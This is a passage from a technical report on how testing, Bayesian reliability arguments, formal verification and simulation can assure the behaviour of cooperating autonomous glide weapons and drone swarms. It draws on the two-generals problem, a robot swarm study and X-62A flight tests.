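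Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three, appear somewhere in the plan. For the 6 links among four weapons, six well-chosen runs include every pair of links in all four states (both working, both broken, and either one broken alone), and twelve runs cover every triple. For the 28 links among eight weapons, eight runs cover every pair, although there are 268 million possible patterns of working and broken links.

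The method assumes that few faults need more than two or three conditions at once, which is a poor assumption for radio links. Cutting one weapon off from three others breaks three links together. A plan that covers every triple of conditions must include that case, but one that covers only pairs might miss it. In a group of eight, cutting one weapon off breaks seven links, so even the plan for triples may miss it. Neither plan varies how long a link stays broken unless the testers list duration as a factor, and duration was the factor that mattered with the two-second rule.

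Automated search is better suited to a factor like duration. A program runs simulated missions across a range of conditions, looks for places where a small change in conditions changes the result a lot, and runs more missions there. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this for finding the limits of good performance and for choosing where to fly live tests. One such program, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, was built for uncrewed vehicles. In the simplest case, the four weapons keep their targets when B goes silent for zero seconds and change them when it goes silent for four. The search tries two seconds, then keeps halving the interval in which the change occurs. After nine runs, it has found the duration at which the weapons change targets to within a hundredth of a second.

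Such a search needs a simulator that represents the real system well enough. If the simulator has no ridges, the search will never find a fault that occurs only behind a ridge. The search can also miss a small, isolated region of failure, because the surrounding results give no sign of it. According to Sparrow and colleagues, no general theory predicts which conditions will trigger emergent behaviour or how large those regions are.

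The 299 tests must be a random sample of real use, so deliberately chosen tests do not count toward them. If a search finds 40 failures in 200 missions, that does not mean the group's failure rate is 20%, because the testers chose missions likely to cause failures. If the search finds none, that is encouraging, but estimating a failure rate from the result requires further assumptions.

### Very low failure rates

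Some failures have to be much rarer than one in a thousand. For systems containing explosives and similar materials, Sparrow and colleagues give typical limits of a one-in-a-million or one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophic failure. Engineers use analysis to support claims that a system meets these limits, which nobody demonstrates by trials alone.

Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to verify a still stricter standard, the one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission that designers of life-critical systems such as aircraft controls have traditionally used. Software that meets this standard fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Observing one failure would therefore take about 1.1 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. An estimate based on that one failure would still have a large statistical error.

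They then considered whether repairing faults during testing could shorten it. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> per input, which the line, if extended, reaches after 23 repairs. But each successive fault causes failures less often, so it takes longer to find. Even if the trend held that far, which nobody could check, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

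Their argument applies to failure rates below about one in ten million per hour. They accept that testers can measure higher rates, and they allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A group of weapons might appear to qualify for this exception, since a simulator that flew a mission every second would complete three million in five weeks. If none failed, that would be enough to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate in simulation. Whether the real weapons would fail as rarely depends on how accurate the simulator is.

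For the four weapons, testing alone could show that the group usually destroys its high-ranked targets, but not that it strikes outside its area less than once in a million releases. Other studies of software reliability reach similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

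### Letting other evidence count

The count of 299 is calculated without any prior knowledge of the weapons. In practice, engineers have read the code, tested the parts and perhaps flown an earlier model. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use that knowledge to set a starting probability that a claim is true, then revise it as test results come in. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true probability of a dangerous failure, which assessors generally cannot know, from the probability they can calculate from their evidence. Bayesian methods use the calculated probability.

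Suppose the only open question is whether the group contains a shared fault that would appear on 1% of releases. An assessor who thinks the chance of such a fault is 50% needs 293 clean releases to bring that chance below 5%. Another assessor, who has carefully inspected the code and puts the chance at 10%, needs only 75, which is 218 fewer releases, or 872 fewer weapons.

That saving depends on the 10% being accurate. If the inspectors were overconfident, 75 clean releases will not reveal it, because a group with the fault would complete them without failing 47% of the time. The method also helps little with very rare faults. If the suspected fault appears once in a million releases, a thousand clean releases reduce a 10% suspicion only to 9.99%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assessor's starting opinion.

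*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) accepts that expert judgement will remain part of such cases and argues for treating the experts' doubt formally. For example, an expert may be 90% sure that a group fails less than once in a thousand releases, but say nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, the group fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next release could then be just over 10%, a hundred times the figure in the expert's claim.

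In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered combining test results with other evidence, such as models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that the combination seems to raise the level of reliability an assessor can support, but not enough to reach ultra-high reliability. The Bayesian reply to Butler and Finelli is therefore strongest where testing was already feasible, and there it could greatly reduce the number of weapons a programme uses up in tests.

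### Judging decisions as well as results

All of these counts record each release only as a success or a failure, which discards most of what happened. Suppose the ridge blocks B's radio for 2.1 seconds instead of three. D treats B as lost, begins its turn toward the northern launcher, hears from B again and turns back in time to hit the command post. All four targets are destroyed, so a tester who only counts hits would record a success. A tester who could read D's internal record would also see that the group had nearly failed, and why.

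Sparrow and colleagues propose collecting that kind of record. They divide a machine's decision into perception (what is out there), reasoning (what it means) and selection (what to do about it), and want instruments that let testers check each separately. D correctly perceived that no message had arrived, but wrongly reasoned that B was lost. Its selection was correct given that conclusion, because the launcher outranked the command post. The builders should therefore change how a weapon decides that another is lost and leave the rule for assigning targets alone.

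The IDA paper also distinguishes incorrect information from incomplete information. A car without temperature data may brake badly on ice even if all its recorded data is correct. D has no map of the terrain, so it could not determine through better reasoning alone whether B had crashed or flown behind a ridge.

Their main real-world case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Writing before investigators had finished, they listed several possible explanations. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for harmless debris, misjudged where she was, or predicted that she would get out of the car's way in time. It might also have recognised the danger but left braking to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and investigators cannot determine which is correct by counting accidents.

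Diagnosis can also show whether a repair is possible. In the paper's radar example, a radar that misses fast-moving vehicles probably has a fault that engineers can fix. If it misses slow ones, engineers can reduce the misses only by accepting more false alarms. A stationary vehicle may look exactly like its background to the radar, in which case no new software would help. The remaining option for a weapon with such a seeker is to narrow its operating envelope.

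The approach requires instruments, which take up space, weight and power that are scarce in a small glide weapon. Impact also destroys any records the weapon has not already transmitted. A machine's internal picture of the world may look nothing like a person's, so testers need a way to translate it before they can compare it with the truth. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this kind of instrumentation but acknowledges that resources for it are lacking and that it may not be enough to make learned components understandable. As of 2018, Sparrow and colleagues knew of no general theory for judging the quality of decisions. Testers could judge decisions only in particular scenarios, which they still had to choose.

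## What mathematical proof can show about a group

However testers choose their runs, they can try only a small share of the situations a group could meet. Formal verification can cover every situation, but only within a mathematical model of the group. Engineers describe the group's behaviour as states and rules and state a property that should always hold. They then prove the property, or have a computer search every possible run of the model for a violation. Because no weapon has to fly, the search can include runs that would be hard to stage on a range, such as those involving an unlikely combination of jamming, terrain and chance events.

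### States, properties and counterexamples

A state is everything the model records at one moment. For the four glide weapons, a simple model might record which target each weapon holds, which of the other weapons it treats as lost, and whether its aim point lies inside the permitted area. A transition is a single step the model allows from one state to the next, such as a message from B arriving at C. The model branches where more than one step is possible, for instance because the message may also fail to arrive. A path is one route through the branches and represents one possible mission.

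Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means that something holds at every moment of a path, F means that it holds at some moment, and an A in front means that the claim applies to every path. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the safety property for weapon B is:

AG ¬(B engages ∧ B's aim point is outside the area)

In words, B never engages anything outside the permitted area, whatever happens. The other three weapons each need the same line. The coordination property for one pair of weapons and one target is:

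AG ¬(B holds the northern launcher ∧ C holds the northern launcher)

In words, B and C never hold the northern launcher at the same time. Four weapons form six pairs, so four targets need 24 such lines. Weapons that never did anything would satisfy all of them, so engineers also need a property that requires progress. AF (some weapon holds the northern launcher) means that on every path some weapon eventually takes the launcher.

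A model checker is a program that tests such a property by exploring the model's whole state space. If the check fails, the program produces a counterexample, the sequence of states that led to the violation (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*). Engineers can then follow every step to the violation, whereas they may have to guess at the cause of a failed flight test.

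This method is good at finding faults like the two-second rule from the coastal mission. If the model allows each weapon only two conditions (working and heard, or destroyed and silent), the checker will find nothing wrong. Once engineers add a third condition, working but silent, the checker can return the coastal mission as a counterexample. To add this condition, engineers need to know only that a radio can fall silent while the weapon still works, not how often ridges block radios.

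The Department of Defense guidebook lists two related methods. In theorem proving, people use interactive software to construct a proof. This method can work even when there are too many states to search. In static analysis, a tool examines the code without running it and looks for known kinds of error, such as two parts of a program waiting forever for each other.

### One lost message

A model with two weapons and one target is small enough to check by hand. Weapon B is 9 km from the target, the northern launcher, and weapon C is 8 km from it. Each weapon broadcasts its distance once, and either message may be lost, so there are four cases to check. Under the nearest-wins rule, a weapon then takes the launcher if its own distance is shorter than any it has received.

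| B's message to C | C's message to B | Who takes the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| arrives | arrives | C |
| lost | arrives | C |
| arrives | lost | B and C |
| lost | lost | B and C |

The coordination property fails in two of the four cases. When only C's message is lost, the counterexample runs as follows:

1. Neither weapon holds the launcher.
2. B broadcasts 9 km, and C receives the message.
3. C broadcasts 8 km, and the message does not reach B.
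4. C compares 8 km with 9 km and takes the launcher.
5. B has only its own 9 km on record, so it takes the launcher too.

Both weapons have followed the rule correctly, and neither has any data showing that something went wrong.

An obvious repair is a confirmation rule, under which a weapon takes the launcher only after the other has replied that it is farther away and gives up its claim. This makes double assignment impossible, which can be proved without a search. Only the farther weapon gives up its claim, and B and C cannot both be the farther one, so at most one of them receives permission. The proof holds for any two distances and any pattern of lost messages.

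But the property that requires progress now fails. If C's message giving its distance does not reach B, B never replies, and if B's reply does not reach C, C keeps waiting. In both cases the launcher survives. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the nearest-wins rule sends both weapons to the launcher 10% of the time, while the confirmation rule sends neither 19% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>).

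The builders might add a message in which C acknowledges B's reply, and have B take the launcher itself if no acknowledgement arrives. But if only the acknowledgement is lost, C has permission and B has stopped waiting, so once again both weapons take the launcher. Adding another message to confirm the acknowledgement doesn't remove the problem, because that message could also be lost.

### The two generals

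Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that this sequence has no end. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) calls the underlying problem the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. It is usually stated as Jim Gray put it in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

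*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no exchange of messages is enough for two generals who must attack together or not at all. If no message arrives, the second general has not heard of the plan, so zero messages are not enough. Suppose that k delivered messages are also not enough, but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the two must attack together, the receiver has to attack even if that message never comes. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Repeating this step from k = 0 rules out every number of messages.

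Any protocol that prevents one general from attacking alone therefore also prevents the generals from attacking together, even when every message gets through, because they cannot rule out that the latest one was lost. Halpern and Moses trace this result to common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A coordinated attack requires common knowledge, but each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge.

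B and C face the generals' problem whenever they should exchange targets in flight. Suppose the wind changes, making it better for B to attack the southern launcher and C the northern one. Each launcher still has one weapon if both switch or neither does, but if only one switches, one launcher has two weapons and the other has none. The same proof shows that if a fixed rule lets the weapons switch only after messages arrive, and never lets one switch alone, they will never switch.

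### What designers give up

Halpern and Moses point out an exception to this result. A fact can be common knowledge without any messages, for example because every processor had it from the start or because all of them share a clock. A planner can therefore load "B attacks the northern launcher at 14:20" into all four weapons, and no lost message can undo the agreement. If the weapons revise that assignment in flight, however, they have no guarantee that they will all make the same change. Since the main reason for connecting them is to allow such revisions, most designers will want to accept some risk of disagreement.

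Designers can usually choose which error to risk. The nearest-wins rule risks sending two weapons to one launcher, and the confirmation rule risks sending none. Against a dangerous air-defence radar, sending two weapons may be a modest waste, while sending none may be a disaster. Near a village, the unit might prefer no attack to an unnecessary second explosion. The specification has to state this military choice, because a checker will always report a failure if it must prove, without conditions, that every target gets a weapon and that no target gets two. One requirement that can pass is that no two weapons hold the same target for more than five seconds while all links work.

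Another option is to accept a small probability of disagreement. In a protocol that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum study, one process picks a secret random number k between 1 and R, the number of rounds of messages, and attaches it to what it sends. Each process counts how many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" its messages support, and acts only if it has received k and its count has reached k. Two processes disagree only if one has reached exactly k and the other is one level short. An enemy who chooses which messages to block, but cannot read k, can cause this with probability 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no protocol does better in the worst case. At two rounds a second, ten seconds of messages leave a 5% chance of disagreement, and cutting that to 0.1% would take more than eight minutes.

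Random losses are much easier to handle than deliberate ones. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network in which each broadcast independently succeeds with probability p and fails with probability q = 1 − p. For two processes and r rounds, the smallest achievable chance of disagreement is min(p<sup>2</sup> + q<sup>2</sup>, q)<sup>r</sup>. With 10% losses, this is 0.1<sup>r</sup>, so six rounds, or three seconds, reduce it to one in a million. If an enemy chooses the losses, the chance after six rounds is still one in six. The two papers define agreement slightly differently, but that can't explain such a large gap.

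The right figure depends on why messages fail. A ridge or a jammer blocks many messages in a row, so the losses are not independent. If every message fails for three seconds, p is zero, and the formula makes disagreement certain for some starting values. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that in the situations this problem represents, the probability of losing a message is often hard to state. A proof that assumes 10% random loss therefore gives a commander little reassurance about a mission against an enemy with jammers.

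Designers can also reduce how much the weapons need to agree on. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots dividing targets with six different methods. In one set of trials, all the robots started with the same map of ten targets and had to settle a complete division before moving. Two methods, DMCHBA and HIPC, succeeded in every condition tested, including the loss of half of all messages. DMCHBA sends no bids. Each robot runs the same calculation on the same data, as the four glide weapons do, so the poor link could not disrupt the division. HIPC does exchange messages, and its success shows that agreement over a poor link can be common in practice even though nobody can guarantee it. Three other methods became unreliable as losses grew.

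DMCHBA's advantage shrinks once the robots move, because they then have to share their positions and finished targets by radio. In the simulated missions, a robot that missed a message saying a target had been visited could go there again. The simulator also never dropped the messages that prevent collisions, but weapons in a jammed area might lose those too.

### Five robots in a cloakroom

Proofs about small examples do not show how well a formal model predicts the behaviour of real machines. Abeywickrama and colleagues tested this with five coat-fetching robots, each 25 cm across. The robots searched a square arena 3.7 m wide for three carriers and took them to a deposit area along one wall. They moved at random and steered away from obstacles.

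The requirements came from AERoS, an assurance process for swarms. No robot was to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one was to enter the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots were to stand still outside the deposit area for over ten seconds. In effect, this allowed none to do so, since one robot in five is 20%.

The team examined the swarm at four levels. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one that included friction, collisions and noise. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. From the recorded data they built formal models and checked about 55 properties with PRISM, a model checker that can also calculate the probability of a violation. Finally, they ran five trials with physical robots, which they tracked with overhead cameras. In these trials they measured only the fire-exit requirement.

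The swarm broke the fire exit rule at all four levels, but how often it did so varied. In the model built from the simple simulator, PRISM produced a counterexample in which a robot was in the red zone by timestep 11. The check for a robot in the red zone found 14 states in that model and 46 in the model built from the detailed simulator. The physical robots spent longer in the forbidden places than the detailed simulator had predicted.

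| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected the physical trials to differ from the simulation, because the robots move at random, the controllers differ between levels, and small inaccuracies add up over a trial. They considered it too expensive to run enough physical trials to see whether the gap would close. The cameras also sometimes lost sight of robots, once for 22.8 seconds, and recorded between 79% and 90% of the positions. Even so, crowding in the amber zone lasted four times as long as in the simulator, and a safety case that relied on the simulated figure would have badly underestimated it.

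The agreement on the broken rule is weaker evidence than it appears. The robots wandered at random and the tape around the red zone had no effect on them, so some were likely to enter the zone. The formal models were not an independent check either, because the team filled them with averages from the simulators. PRISM searched every path consistent with those averages, but it could not find an event that no simulated robot had produced. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes corroboration as combining consistent evidence from diverse methods. Agreement adds the most confidence when each method could have contradicted the others, and here only the physical trials could realistically have done so.

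The modelling did help the designers more modestly. The verification engineers got them to add a separate state for dropping off a carrier, which the simple simulator had originally lacked. PRISM also showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding each other than working, which the team recognised could lead to a permanent standstill.

### Too many states

A realistic model of the four weapons would be much larger than the cloakroom model. The weapons' records of which others are lost already have 4,096 combinations. Suppose the model also records which target each weapon holds, if any (5 possibilities per weapon), and which square kilometre of the permitted area each is over (600 possibilities). The targets give 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625, combinations and the positions about 130 billion. Multiplying the three figures gives about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. A checker that examined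 a million states a second would need over 10,000 years to examine them all. However, many of those states could never occur, and good tools avoid examining states one at a time.

Engineers therefore simplify their models. The Bristol team counted how many robots were searching, fetching or avoiding without recording which ones. Five robots in six possible conditions make 7,776 arrangements if each robot is tracked individually, but only 252 if just the totals matter. Counting totals is less useful for weapons, because B and D hold different targets and it matters which of them has gone silent. A model of B and C can replace their positions with which one is nearer, but each such simplification needs its own argument that it leaves out nothing important.

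Much recent research extends what engineers can state and check about a group. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds statements about what each agent knows to temporal logic, so an engineer could check whether B ever drops a target without knowing that C has taken it. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) describes a logic with operators for the network of links between agents, and mentions the use of model checking to certify the rules self-driving vehicles follow in convoy.

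Little of this work has been tested on groups of real aircraft. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms. Only 8% reported any outdoor experiment, and only 1% involved more than three uncrewed aircraft. The paper also reports 140 outdoor flights, in six deployments and with real losses of communication, by a swarm running a formal method called reachability analysis on board. This method calculates every position an aircraft could reach within a set time. If the regions for two aircraft do not overlap, the two cannot collide in that time. The flights are a notable advance on simulation, but the method checks for collisions, not whether a group divides its targets correctly.

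### Learned components

A hand-written rule like nearest-wins is close to a formal model, because an engineer can list its states and steps. A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers came from training. Nothing in it corresponds to "B counts C as lost", so an engineer has no obvious way to reduce it to a few meaningful states. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that such black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested situations.

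Proofs about neural networks are possible when the inputs are few and have clear meanings. The basic method takes a range of inputs and calculates the range of possible outputs. Suppose a small network copies an input x, which lies between 0 and 1, into two units and subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. But a tool that tracks only the range of each unit calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half separately narrows the calculated output to between −0.5 and 0.5, which is enough to prove it.

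Such splitting takes a lot of computation in large networks. In a common design, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it has two modes. A network with 300 such units has up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of modes. Tools can rule out most of these combinations when the range of inputs is narrow, but they have to examine more as the range widens. If four weapons run the same network and react to one another, the number of cases multiplies again with every exchange of messages.

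For a seeker, specifying what to prove is an even greater obstacle than computing the proof. Engineers can write a formula for "the aim point is inside the area", but nobody has one for "this picture contains a missile launcher". They can prove that small changes in brightness do not alter the label a network gives to one particular picture, but that proof does not cover a launcher under a camouflage net that appears in none of the pictures tested. Chance and colleagues report the view that full proof at design time is intractable for complex, highly automated systems. This is one reason engineers prefer to prove properties of a small monitor that limits the learned part during flight.

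### The model and the weapon

A proof can be free of errors and still not describe the real weapons. The proof for the confirmation rule is valid, but it assumes that the distances to the launcher stay fixed while B and C exchange messages. Suppose that after sending 9 km and 8 km, both weapons detour around a hill and are now each 10 km from the launcher. B compares its 10 km with C's old figure of 8 km, concludes that it is farther away, and gives up its claim. C compares its 10 km with B's old 9 km and does the same. Each treats the other's reply as permission, and both take the launcher. The builders could make the proof apply again by having the weapons compare only distances measured at the same moment, provided that the clocks on B and C agree.

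The safety property is easier to guarantee, because a weapon can obey it without coordinating with other weapons. Suppose B's software rejects any aim point within 300 m of the edge of the permitted area. If the combined error of navigation and steering never exceeds 300 m, B cannot strike outside the area, even if its radio fails. The margin excludes about 5% of the 600 square kilometres. But the 300 m error limit comes from measurement rather than proof. GPS jamming might double the error, and a weapon with a damaged wing may fall well outside the boundary whatever its software commands.

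The guidebook therefore cautions that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world, and that it requires expensive specialists and tools. For the four weapons, that money is probably best spent on verifying the rules for dividing targets and the check of the area, which are short, written by hand and shared by every weapon. Each assumption behind those proofs then gives testers something specific to measure, such as how far the clocks drift apart during a flight or how large the navigation error grows when someone jams GPS near the ridge.

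## What simulation can show and how simulators are checked

Releasing the four glide weapons thousands of times would be too expensive, so most of the evidence about them has to come from simulators. A simulator can run missions that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, and can repeat a mission with only one detail changed. But it contains only the conditions that someone built into it, so the Department of Defense seems to overstate what simulation can do when its 2025 guidebook presents it as a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases". The department also lists overreliance on simulated results among the risks.

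### From software to real aircraft

Testers usually start by simulating everything in software, including the weapons, their radios, the weather and the enemy, then replace simulated parts with real ones step by step. Thousands of all-software missions can run overnight, so this first stage is the quickest way to find errors in the rules themselves. If the simulated coast has a ridge that blocks radio signals, the fault in the two-second rule should appear within a few runs.

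That speed is not always available. The Department of Defense notes that some decision software works properly only in real time, so running it faster can make the results less realistic. If the glide weapons had such software and a mission lasted ten minutes, three million simulated missions would take 57 years on one set of computers, or three weeks on a thousand sets.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the weapon's real computer and radio on a bench, and a simulator feeds them the signals they would receive in flight. This can expose faults in timing and connections. For example, the calculation that divides targets among the weapons might take a hundredth of a second on a desktop machine but 0.7 seconds on the weapon's small processor, which also has to process seeker images. Broadcasts arrive every half second, so the weapon would fall behind and act on old positions. However,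 the bench does not move, and the radio signals usually travel through a cable rather than over terrain.

Testers can fly the software on a surrogate, a cheaper vehicle such as a small drone that stands in for the weapon and can be landed and flown again the same day. Surrogate flights can reveal that a banking aircraft blocks its own antenna, or that wind upsets the timing of an attack. They can also hide faults. On the coastal mission, B and D turned toward the wrong targets and were too low to turn back. A drone with an engine would climb and go around again, so the same error would look like a short delay. The Department of Defense warns that small surrogates may behave differently from the full system, miss interactions between its parts, and carry less computing power.

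Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing combines real vehicles with two kinds of simulation. "Virtual" means that real people operate simulated systems, and "constructive" means that the people are simulated too. Four real drones could face fifty simulated missiles without being endangered by them. The main weakness is that the drones receive the missiles' positions as data while their cameras record empty sky, so the test does not check whether they can detect a missile. The simulated and real worlds also have to stay synchronised. If the position of a missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives 0.2 seconds late, it is off by 60 metres.

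### The Golden Horde Colosseum

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) combined all of these steps in one programme. After live drops of its collaborative bombs, it turned Golden Horde into a test environment called the Colosseum. According to AFCEA, the environment pairs each real weapon with a digital twin, a virtual copy that engineers can test and change. AFRL lists software-only simulation, hardware-in-the-loop simulation and surrogate drones as the basic tools, which let a developer take a new algorithm from desktop simulation to flight without using up a bomb.

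The first drop of the early bombs revealed problems in the weapon software. AFCEA reports that the team corrected them, checked the new software in hardware-in-the-loop simulation and flew again. The simulation was useful for confirming repairs, but some of the faults had appeared only in flight. Engineers also need to correct a digital twin after each flight and update it with each new software version. Otherwise, they will be testing an outdated version of the weapon.

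The Colosseum also serves as a contest between suppliers. *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* (Sprague, 2021) describes the first round, Protovision. The Georgia Tech Research Institute and a team from the laboratory competed alongside six companies: Autonodyne, EpiSci, L3Harris, Lockheed Martin, Shield AI, and Systems & Technology Research. The organisers planned a virtual competition every quarter, and the winners were to fly their algorithms on drones in 2022. The article appeared at the launch, so it contains plans but no results.

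A shared simulator lets an authority compare eight algorithms under identical conditions, which separate demonstrations by eight vendors would not. But the winner's score will usually be too high. If all eight algorithms have a true success rate of 80%, and each flies 25 different missions drawn at random, the best score will average about 91% by luck alone. Running the winner again on new missions removes this bias, but not the bias toward algorithms that happen to exploit a mistake in the simulator. If simulated radios work through hills, an algorithm that relies on constant messages may win every round and then fail on a real coast. Only the drone flights could expose that, and only if some take place near hills.

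### Two real drones and three simulated aircraft

The US Navy used LVC testing for collaborative aircraft on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. Southern Maryland News Net reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A drones, jets the Navy normally uses as targets for gunnery and missile practice. A virtual F/A-18 fighter, acting as mission lead, directed the drones to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as instructed.

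| Part of the mission | On the day | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Two real drones | Larger groups, and the aircraft the Navy will eventually buy |
| Mission lead | A virtual F/A-18 | Commanding drones from the cockpit of a real fighter |
| Opponents | Two simulated aircraft | Finding and identifying a real opponent with sensors |

Taylor (2026), in *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*, confirms which parts were real and adds that the event advanced a standard set of interfaces between autonomy software and aircraft. LVC testing suits that purpose well because the connections either work or fail. A Navy official called the demonstration the team's first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator. An August test had already checked the control laws and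 basic behaviours, so the Navy was adding difficulty in steps.

Neither account mentions jamming, decoys or weapons, or reports how many times the drones ran the mission and how often they succeeded. The event shows that two real aircraft could carry out a defensive task against opponents whose positions came from a computer, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. It also provides little evidence about joint decisions, because the published description says the drones followed a leader's tasking and doesn't explain whether they divided the work between themselves.

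### Does simulated skill carry over to flight?

The best public evidence on this question concerns a single aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt so that software can fly it while a safety pilot watches. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) describes the plan, which was to develop the algorithms in simulation and fly them on small drones before moving to full-size aircraft. In 2020 one algorithm beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team then skipped the small drones, which saved at least a year.

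The first flights took place in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 that month, shared between DARPA's programme and one of the laboratory's own, all against simulated opponents. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's programme, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the test pilot school that flew the aircraft, describes "many deviations" from simulation, even though the aircraft received perfect data about the situation instead of having to work it out from sensors.

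The programme made 21 test flights by September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The last stage was dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, which began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour, as close as 2,000 feet. The safety pilots never had to switch the software off during them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) adds that the team tested whether the software obeyed collision-avoidance and combat training rules, and that the department did not disclose who won.

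The 21 flights are evidence that learned software can move from a simulator to a fighter without endangering the crew, but they are weaker evidence that the software is reliable. The software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights did not test one fixed product. Even 21 clean flights with unchanged software would rule out only failure rates above about 13%. The safety record also depended partly on automatic limits that protected the aircraft. The Air Current quotes a safety pilot, Bill Gray, who credits those limits with making every test count as low risk despite "completely unproven robots" at the controls.

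Lockheed Martin and the test pilot school tested the transfer more directly in 2025, in the Have Remy project. Aerospace America reports that engineers trained dozens of software agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved up to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A, over about six flights. The participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. The aircraft mostly rolled, pulled and weaved as expected. Once, instead of banking left to turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats.

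The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin's claim that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The claim is plausible for flying the aircraft, but the missiles existed only in the live-virtual-constructive (LVC) environment, so the flights could not show whether the same manoeuvres would defeat a real missile. If the missile model used in flight had the same errors as the one used in training, the agents could have exploited those errors in both.

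Later work has begun to close some of these gaps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports flights in which the software used an actual infrared sensor, although the judgement that it did so reliably comes from a Lockheed Martin executive. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the operational fleet. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* describes flights with several such aircraft only as a plan. The X-62A results therefore do not show whether coordination learned in a simulator works over real radios.

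### Checking the simulator

Simulators need verification and validation too. Validation means checking that a simulator's results match the real world closely enough for a particular use. Accreditation is an authority's decision to accept the simulator for that use. The Pentagon covers all three in a separate instruction, 5000.61. Since accreditation is for a particular use, a simulator that is good enough for training planners may be useless for estimating how often a weapon leaves its permitted area.

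The basic way to check a simulator is to fly a real mission, run the same mission in the simulator and compare the two. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) provides a small example with racing drones. The researchers flew each drone through a course three times, for 12 seconds each, while the battery ran down from full to nearly empty. They then repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions and scored both versions the same way.

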